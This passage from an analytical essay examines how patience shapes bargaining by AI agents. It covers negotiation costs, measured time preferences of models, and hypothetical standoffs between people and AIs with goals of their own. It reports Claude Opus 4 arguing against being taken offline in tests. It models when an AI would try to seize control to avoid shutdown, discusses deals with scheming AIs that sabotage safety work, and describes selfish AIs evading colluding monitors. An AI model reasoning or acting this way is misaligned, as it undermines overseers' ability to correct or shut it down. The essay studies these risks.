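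Such reports show that the systems are in use, but not that they get better terms than a human negotiator would. A company's own figures wouldn't settle this either, because the company chooses which suppliers deal with the bot and may choose the easy ones. A better test would assign suppliers at random to a bot or a human buyer, then compare the terms and how long the talks took.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the competition between negotiating agents, described a common belief that "a robot will be endlessly patient in ways humans are not". If people believe this, they might give in to an AI sooner than to a person. But agents negotiated only with other agents in that competition, so it couldn't test whether people hold the belief or act on it.

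Shapira and colleagues came closest to testing whether people act on an AI's patience. In their games with human players, the AI lost between nothing and 20% of its gain with each round of delay, and some players knew the percentage. But the paper doesn't report people's results against more and less patient opponents. The model also had information about its own losses from delay, so it may have bargained differently when it was more patient.

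None of these studies varies only how long the AI can visibly wait. A clearer test could have people bargain with an agent that always follows the same strategy. Researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that the agent's owner loses a tenth of its gain with each day of delay, and the other half that the owner loses nothing. If people yield because the AI can wait, the second group should make the agent better offers and refuse fewer of its offers. A further group could bargain with human opponents who have the same delay costs, to show whether people react differently to patience in an AI.

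Participants would also need time to wait, since a patient opponent has little advantage in a session that ends within the hour. They would need to see evidence of how much the agent's owner loses from delay, which Liang and Xu distinguish from the patience written into the agent's prompt.

The experiment would have to be larger than the one in Osaka, where 26 students in each group were enough to detect a difference of 3.5 points in opening offers. Kim and colleagues found that patience raised people's demands from each other by only about two points in 100. We roughly estimate that reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 100 people in each group.

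## What waiting costs an AI agent

An AI agent doesn't get bored, and it can wait a month for a reply without charging for its time. When it bargains for a firm, however, the firm still loses from delay, and most of those losses are the same whether a person or a model negotiates. A system with its own goals would have different losses, because its developer might replace it before it achieved those goals.

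### An agent bargaining for a firm

Running the agent costs very little. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists $0.08 for each hour an agent runs and no charge while it waits for the next message. The firm using the agent also pays for the text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In Anthropic's example, an hour of active work with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58 in total. Alibaba Cloud charges 0.5 yuan (about $0.07) an hour, plus the model's fees.

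Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to negotiate a one-year supply contract that will gain the firm $100,000, and the firm's cost of capital is 10% a year. The talks last 30 days. The agent works for ten hours and sits idle for the other 710, and a manager paid $60 an hour spends half an hour checking each of ten offers.

| Possible loss to the firm over 30 days | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten hours of active work by the agent | $5.80 |
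| 710 hours of idle time | $0 |
| The manager's time | $300 |
| Getting the whole gain a month later | $820 |
| Losing a month of the contract, if its end date is fixed | $8,200 |
| Missing a deadline after which the parts are useless | $100,000 |

Using an agent does nothing to reduce the last three losses. They determine the firm's economic patience, whatever strategic patience it gives the agent.

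Human review costs about 50 times as much as the computing in this example. It also adds delay, since an agent that could answer in seconds may have to wait until Monday for the manager. Liang and Xu mention approval rules and human sign-off among the usual safeguards in procurement systems but deliberately left them out of their experiment, so real agents may be slower and more expensive than the ones they tested.

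Cheap replies help an agent when both sides have to keep talking. With Claude Opus 5.5, a reply costs about four cents if the agent reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000. A person who takes ten minutes over each reply, at $30 an hour, spends $5 worth of time. In Rubinstein's game with fixed costs per round, that difference would give the agent's side nearly everything. But the person can name a price and then stop replying, or send an agent too. The outcome then depends on how much each further week without a deal costs the two principals.

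The agent doesn't tire, either, whereas a human negotiator who has said no 49 times may give in just to end the talks. The agent's fiftieth refusal costs more than its first only because it has a longer transcript to reread. At 500 tokens a message, rereading 100 messages costs 20 cents, or less if the provider still has the text cached.

The larger benefit is probably that one firm can run many negotiations at once. If a firm pays a buyer $60 an hour and each supplier takes two hours, the firm loses money on haggling unless it gains at least $120. With an agent, much smaller contracts can be worth haggling over, as long as nobody has to check each one. Liang and Xu point out that running many negotiations multiplies systematic errors as well as gains.

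Parallel talks can also improve the terms of a single deal. If the firm is bargaining with ten suppliers and one offers a contract the firm values at $60,000, that offer becomes its outside option with the other nine.

An agent may also fail to act on its principal's urgency. *LLM Rationalis?* tested six versions of its house sale, varying which side was under time pressure and had a poor alternative. When the prompt included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini agents settled at a median price of $225,000 in all six. That consistency could help a seller hide its desperation, but here $225,000 was the lowest price the seller would accept.

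### Do models have a time preference?

An agent with no instructions about delay has to rely on whatever time preference it acquired in training. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, tried to measure this preference in 16 models. They asked each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They repeated every question 20 times, changing the order of the options, then calculated the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

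The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most were between 4% and 8%. If agents with the lowest and highest rates bargained with each other, the more patient one would get 75% of the surplus under the frequent-offer formula. Newer models tended to answer more consistently. In a further test of six models, adding a name for the user had almost no effect on the rate.

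These answers may have little to do with the models' own patience, because the models were choosing for someone else. A rate of around 5% is close to an ordinary interest rate, and a sensible financial adviser might use it too. The models also dropped their default rate easily. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models that took this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time on average.

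Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) got different results with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, they found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. By these estimates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to the people and between $88 and $95 to the models. At 11.4% a year, the highest rate in *EconEvals*, the same $100 would be worth $99. The two studies didn't test the same models, but a difference this large suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on the questions.

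Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some versions had a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the larger sum about half the time anyway, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

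They also changed the small model's preference without changing the prompt. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity multiplied the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. If this works in larger models, a firm could alter its agent's patience, and an opponent who read the agent's instructions could not detect the change from them.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't respond to rewards and delays as a model with an ordinary time preference should. Such a model should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows, and less willing as the delay grows.

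The wording of the question also affects how patient a model is. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found that GPT was more patient in languages that mark the future tense weakly.

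The newest large models therefore seem to give fairly stable answers to simple questions about money, but there is little reason to think the rates implied by those answers also govern their bargaining. No plausible annual interest rate could produce the discount factor of 0.59 per round that Deng and colleagues inferred from their patient Gemini agents. Fish and colleagues leave open whether their rates apply in other settings.

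### The discount factor used in training

Developers sometimes use a discount factor when they train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that developers choose this factor mostly for computational convenience. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value. If each step takes a second, that delay is less than two minutes, and nobody would expect the finished model to discount a two-minute wait that heavily.

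The discount factor used in training influences which behaviour is strengthened. A low factor favours actions that pay off within a few steps, so the model may learn to finish quickly. But the trained model need not use that factor in its decisions, and a habit of saving steps in a coding task may not affect how it treats weeks of delay in a negotiation. A factor of 1, meaning no discounting, doesn't guarantee patience either, because if every training task ends within an hour, the model is never rewarded for waiting a month.

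Evolution shows that even when we know roughly what a process selected for, we can't simply infer the discount rate of what it produced. In the theory that Tannira and Bettencourt review, natural selection leads animals to discount future offspring according to their risk of dying and the growth of the population. But the discount rates predicted from the risk of death alone are 10 to 100 times lower than the rates researchers measure in people and animals.

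### An AI with goals of its own

Suppose instead that an AI system wants something for itself, such as computing time for a project its developer doesn't care about. It isn't clear that any current model has goals like this that last from one conversation to the next. But if one did, its loss from waiting would come from the risk that something would prevent it from ever getting the computing time, rather than from a firm's capital costs and deadlines. Tannira and Bettencourt consider this kind of risk the most important source of discounting in general.

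Say the AI has no time preference, but its developer might replace it at any moment, and it can expect to last one year. The chance of replacement per unit of time is then 100% a year. This doesn't make replacement within the year certain, since a constant risk of that size leaves a 37% chance of lasting longer. The AI's effective discount rate is 0% + 100% = 100% a year. If it exchanges offers quickly with a person who discounts at 5%, its share of the surplus is

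5/(100 + 5) = 4.8%

On a surplus of £20,000, the AI gets £952 and the person gets £19,048. Giving the AI a time preference of 5% a year, similar to the rates in *EconEvals*, would lower its share only from 4.8% to 4.5%, so the risk of replacement matters far more than time preference.

This calculation assumes that only the AI's payoff is at risk, which requires that the person can get the same terms from whatever replaces the AI. The table shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

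| What happens if the developer replaces the AI before a deal | AI's share |
|---|---|
| A successor with other goals gives the person the same terms | 5% |
| The deal disappears for both | 51% |
| The person gets the whole surplus without the AI | 2% |
| A successor with the same goals continues the talks | 100% |

The 51% share is another case of a shared risk making two unequal bargainers nearly equal. The 2% share could result from competition. If the AI is selling a service that a newer system might soon offer for free, the person may gain from waiting while the AI loses. New systems arrive often enough for this to matter. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* imply that the company launched three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026.

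If a successor is certain to keep the AI's goals, the AI loses nothing by being replaced, so its effective discount rate is zero and the formula gives it the whole surplus. With a 90% chance that the successor keeps the goals, the effective rate is 10% and the AI gets only a third. It needs a 95% chance to get half. The AI gets these shares only if the person believes the probabilities, and an AI that expects to be replaced has an obvious reason to say that its successor will keep its goals.

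Preserving the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could have the same effect. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. But stored weights help only if someone runs them again while the gain is still available. An AI with no time preference wouldn't mind spending 20 years in storage if it were sure of returning to collect the gain. If it had only a 50% chance of returning, its effective discount rate would be 50% and its share 9%. The essay *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a welcome precedent but expresses doubt that preservation does models much direct good.

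### How long models last

A life of one year is slightly short for a current commercial model. Counting from the dates in their names, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 before Anthropic retired them. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months, though a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 will last until January 2027. With an expected life of 16 months, the AI in the example would have an effective discount rate of 75% and a share of about 6%.

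However, these retirements are announced in advance. Anthropic lists most of its current models as available for at least a year after launch, and it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models. A new model therefore faces almost no risk of scheduled retirement during a two-week negotiation. If it also had no time preference, it would be the more patient side. A model near its retirement date would be more like a bargainer with a firm deadline, and the result could depend on who made the last offer.

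Some risks come with less warning. OpenAI may retire a model faster for safety or legal reasons, and retraining can remove a goal even if the product keeps its name. An AI's goal may also last for much less time than the model does. If the goal lasts only one conversation, and conversations average an hour, the AI's share in the formula is almost zero.

Retirement isn't always final, either. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying subscribers can still use it. It doesn't promise the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running. OpenAI may also sell some customers continued access after a model's shutdown date.

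This matters to bargaining only if the AI counts replacement as a loss. Some evidence suggests that models can behave as if they do. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. This fits the example, in which a successor's goals matter more than being replaced. The model strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical options.

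Other models have reacted more calmly. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it beforehand. Claude Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with retirement but hoped that its "spark" would endure in future models. Anthropic warns that the context of such interviews can bias the answers, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model would do in a negotiation. An AI that truly didn't mind being replaced and had no time preference would have no reason of its own to hurry.

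## Standoffs between people and AI systems with goals of their own

Suppose an AI system wants computing power for a project of its own, people want the same computers for something else, and neither side can seize them. Some writers expect people to give way because the AI can wait longer. Nobody has observed a standoff like this, so the argument rests on models and on comparisons with human disputes.

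The argument for such standoffs starts from a conflict of goals. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects this conflict because developers can't reliably give a system the goals they intend, and because power and resources help with almost any goal. The AI may also be more patient than people. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, suggests that a hostile AI with no natural lifespan could wait while people came to depend on it. People have short lives, as Yampolskiy notes, and their leaders also face elections and commercial rivals. The argument also assumes that neither side can easily impose its will on the other. Goldstein considers only AIs with roughly human-level power, because a far stronger one would have no need to bargain.

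If all this holds, people should concede more. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) counts patience as part of an AI's bargaining power, along with commitment and speed of action. In Mohseni's model, increasing that power never raises people's share.

AI systems' goals may not conflict with people's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for many goals, but doesn't assume that real systems' goals will be drawn at random, and allows that they may turn out to be benign. A system also needs a long-term goal to have a reason to seek power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of a system that must fetch coffee within five minutes, which gains nothing from power that takes longer than that to acquire.

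### Whether the AI can afford to wait

Waiting is risky for an AI that people can retrain or replace, as *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of getting what it wants by force today and would have a 50% chance in a year if it kept its goal. If there is a 70% chance that retraining removes that goal in the meantime, waiting gives it a 0.3 × 50% = 15% chance, so it does better to act now. Waiting is the better choice only if the risk of retraining is below 60%.

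Patience can make this problem worse. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of reward per step and faces a fixed risk of permanent shutdown at each step unless it takes control. Its future rewards shrink by its discount factor and again by its chance of surviving the step. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. If we suppose instead that it can fail, leaving the AI with nothing, and that trying has no other cost, a 1% risk of shutdown per step gives these results:

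| AI's discount factor per step | Value of cooperating | Value of secure control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | Never worth trying |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The most patient AI has the most to lose from a shutdown, so it will try to prevent one at lower odds of success than a less patient AI would accept. This is the opposite of Yampolskiy's picture, but the model only lets the AI try now or never. If it could try later, an AI whose odds were improving quickly might wait.

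People could reduce an AI's incentive to fight by making shutdown less likely. If the risk fell from 1% to 0.1% per step, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would need a 92% chance of success for fighting to be worthwhile, instead of 51%. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes doing this by guaranteeing AI systems' existence in law. But an AI that no longer feared shutdown would also be a more patient bargainer, so people might avoid a fight but have to accept worse terms. They would also find it harder to correct a system that turned out to be dangerous.

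### Whether people would be in more of a hurry

People can set up institutions that outlast them. Elliott Management waited 14 years for Argentina to pay, and a government department or a charitable trust can wait much longer. But an institution is patient only if it keeps the same aim, and a country may be unable to promise what it will do after the next election. Argentina's position on the holdout creditors changed with its president, even though the state itself endured.

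Elections don't always make leaders concede, either. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how an insecure leader may reject a deal that would benefit the country. Suppose that a leader enjoys 80% of the country's gains while in office and 20% after losing it. The leader has a 50% chance of staying in office under peace and a 90% chance after winning a war. The country has a 70% chance of winning, and war destroys a tenth of what is at stake. The country would gain from any settlement that gave it more than 63%, and the other side would give up as much as 73%, but the leader would hold out for 93%, so they fight. Powell was writing about human rivals, but a government might take a hard line against an AI for the same reason.

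Commercial rivalry seems more likely to weaken people's bargaining position. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Patient chip makers could therefore do badly even against an impatient AI. They would do better selling jointly, but the benefits would go to whoever controlled the chips, and other people might see little of them.

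### When one side is growing stronger

So far, we have mostly treated the two sides' strength as fixed. If an AI is becoming more powerful, people may have a reason to act early even if delay itself would do them little harm. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains this as a commitment problem, in which the rising side can't credibly promise to be generous once it is strong.

Suppose people and an AI must divide 100 units of resources this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a fight this year would control both years' resources, but fighting would destroy a tenth of them. People have an 80% chance of winning this year. If neither side fights this year, the AI grows stronger, and people's chance of winning falls to 20% next year.

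If people fight now, they get 0.8 × 180 = 144 units on average and the AI gets 36. If they don't fight, the most the AI can offer them this year is all 100 units. Next year the AI could get 0.8 × 90 = 72 units by fighting, so it will leave people no more than 28. Peace therefore gives people at most 128 units, so they do better to fight.

Both sides would rather split the two years' units, with 150 for people and 50 for the AI, than fight. But people would have to receive at least 50 of their units next year, when the AI would have no reason to hand over more than 28. So the two sides fight now, even though they agree about each other's strength and neither wants a fight for its own sake. Fearon points out that the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack.

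Waiting is also poor evidence of patience. Suppose both sides in this example value next year's units half as much as this year's. Fighting is then worth 108 to people and peace is worth up to 114, so the two sides can settle. The AI would get 27 by fighting this year and at least 36 by waiting, so it waits. It discounts the future as steeply as people do and waits because it expects to be stronger, though an observer might think it unusually patient. The people in the example attack only if they are patient enough. Similarly, in Powell's model, a large shift in power leads to war only if the future matters enough.

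A slower shift would make peace possible. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50%, next year's bargain would give them between 45 and 55 units, and peace would be worth at least 145. Fearon notes that a rising state can also avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Patell and Guest (2026) apply a similar idea to governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

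The theory has some historical support. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it had grown stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but doesn't explain the war by itself.

### Goldstein's case for conflict and its critics

Goldstein applies this theory to AI. Capabilities could jump suddenly as developers use more data and computing power, or as AI systems help to improve their successors, and a sudden jump is harder to bargain over than steady growth. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as people would be if they let the AI improve itself. If such an issue can't be divided, the dispute is closer to a war of attrition, in which the side that seems weaker may give in at once.

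The two sides may also disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a conflict. If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, and fighting over 100 units would destroy a tenth of them, each expects 63 units from a fight, and no division of the 100 gives both that much. Goldstein also worries that a fight would be hard to contain, because AIs may have no cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for the same restraint. Proposed remedies include better measurement, limits on the growth of capabilities, and property rights that would make trade with people worth preserving.

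None of this requires the AI to be patient, so Goldstein's argument doesn't show that people would slowly give way. If anything, it suggests that they might act too soon.

One objection raised in a forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* is that war is so destructive that AIs would usually compromise. Goldstein accepts that most conflicts end peacefully but argues that the usual conditions for peace may be missing between people and AIs.

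Mohseni argues that even a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off than they were before AI. Suppose AI lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources, so that they need only 10% of the total to live as well as before. An AI that cares nothing for them will give up no more than it gains from their cooperation. If it could produce 80% of its output without them, it would give up at most 20%, so people could still get the 10% they need. If it could produce 95% alone, it would give up at most 5%. People could then get their 10% only if they could also threaten to reduce its output by more than another 5%.

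In Mohseni's model, patience affects where the bargain falls within the possible range, but even very patient people can't get more than their cooperation and threats are worth. Mohseni assumes that AIs will need people less and less, but people will keep some bargaining power if they keep finding new work that AIs depend on.

### Making deals with AI systems

Several recent proposals call for paying an AI to cooperate before it becomes powerful. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers trading with an AI that secretly has goals of its own but has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, by itself or through a successor. The AI expects a more capable model to replace it soon, so it has a reason to trade. It might reveal its misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research, and in return people would donate money to a foundation whose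 trustees represent its interests.

The trustees would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. If they invested $1 million at 5% a year, it would grow to $1.63 million in ten years. That payment is worth $1 million today to an AI that discounts at 5% a year, but only about $28,000 to one that discounts at 50%. Here a patient AI is easier to make a deal with because it will accept delayed payment. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) also uses delayed payment. An AI would behave well for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would pay it later if they could verify that it had done so and that it would spend the money acceptably.

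In these deals, people have to promise an AI more if it distrusts them. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, a guaranteed 1% of them is worth as much to it as a 1% chance of getting everything. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that people will keep their promise, they have to promise 5% for the offer to be worth the same.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. If an AI's satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, it would accept a guaranteed 0.01% of all resources in place of a 1% chance of getting everything. If it thought a promise only 20% likely to be kept, it would accept a promise of 0.25%. People could then offer much less to reach a deal, provided that the training worked on a system whose other goals had gone wrong.

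An AI has good reasons to distrust its developer's promises, since it can't sue and the developer can invent whole situations to test it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sketches rules a company could adopt to make its promises more believable. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding long promises where possible, by buying things people can check quickly and paying in ways they can't reverse. It also warns that if AI advances very fast, there may be little time when systems are strong enough to need a deal but not yet so strong that they don't want one.

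According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic ran the one small real test so far. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to Fish. The experiment shows that a model can respond to a genuine offer, but not that it would accept payment in place of power or remember a bargain years later.

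Enforcing an agreement is also hard for people. Even if an AI signs a contract while it is weak, people need some way to hold it to the terms once it is strong. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still halt AI development. If another AI enforces the contract, people have to trust that AI.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes contracts that AI agents can't break, including limits on what they can charge. It cautions that credible commitments can also make threats more believable. An AI that could bind itself to keep a promise might also be able to bind itself never to accept less than a 90% share.

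### Many systems instead of one

The argument usually treats AI as a single bargainer. Copies of one model with the same goal might be as patient as a single bargainer, because each would count another copy's success as its own. Systems with different goals would compete, and each would risk losing the deal to a rival by waiting.

Suppose ten AIs want the same contract with a person, and each of an AI's nine rivals has a 2% chance per month of getting it first. This risk, like the risk of replacement, makes even an AI with no time preference impatient, with an effective discount rate of 216% a year. Against a person who discounts at 5% and can get the same terms from any of the AIs, it would get only about 2% of the surplus. The person would lose this advantage if the AIs agreed not to undercut one another. Goldstein suggests building them with varied designs, which might make coordination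 harder.

*Against Coercion* expresses the hope that law-abiding AIs would join people in stopping any system that tried to seize power, since they would lose by it too. Mohseni's model shows when such policing could fail. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave 10% of their resources to people, selfish AIs keep everything, and AIs with more resources spread faster. If monitors catch 30% of the selfish AIs and take half their resources, the expected penalty is 15%. That is more than the 10% well-behaved AIs give up, so selfish AIs spread more slowly. But if the monitors come from the same population, some will be selfish and won't report the others. Once more than a third of the population is selfish, the expected penalty falls below 10%, and selfish AIs take over the population.
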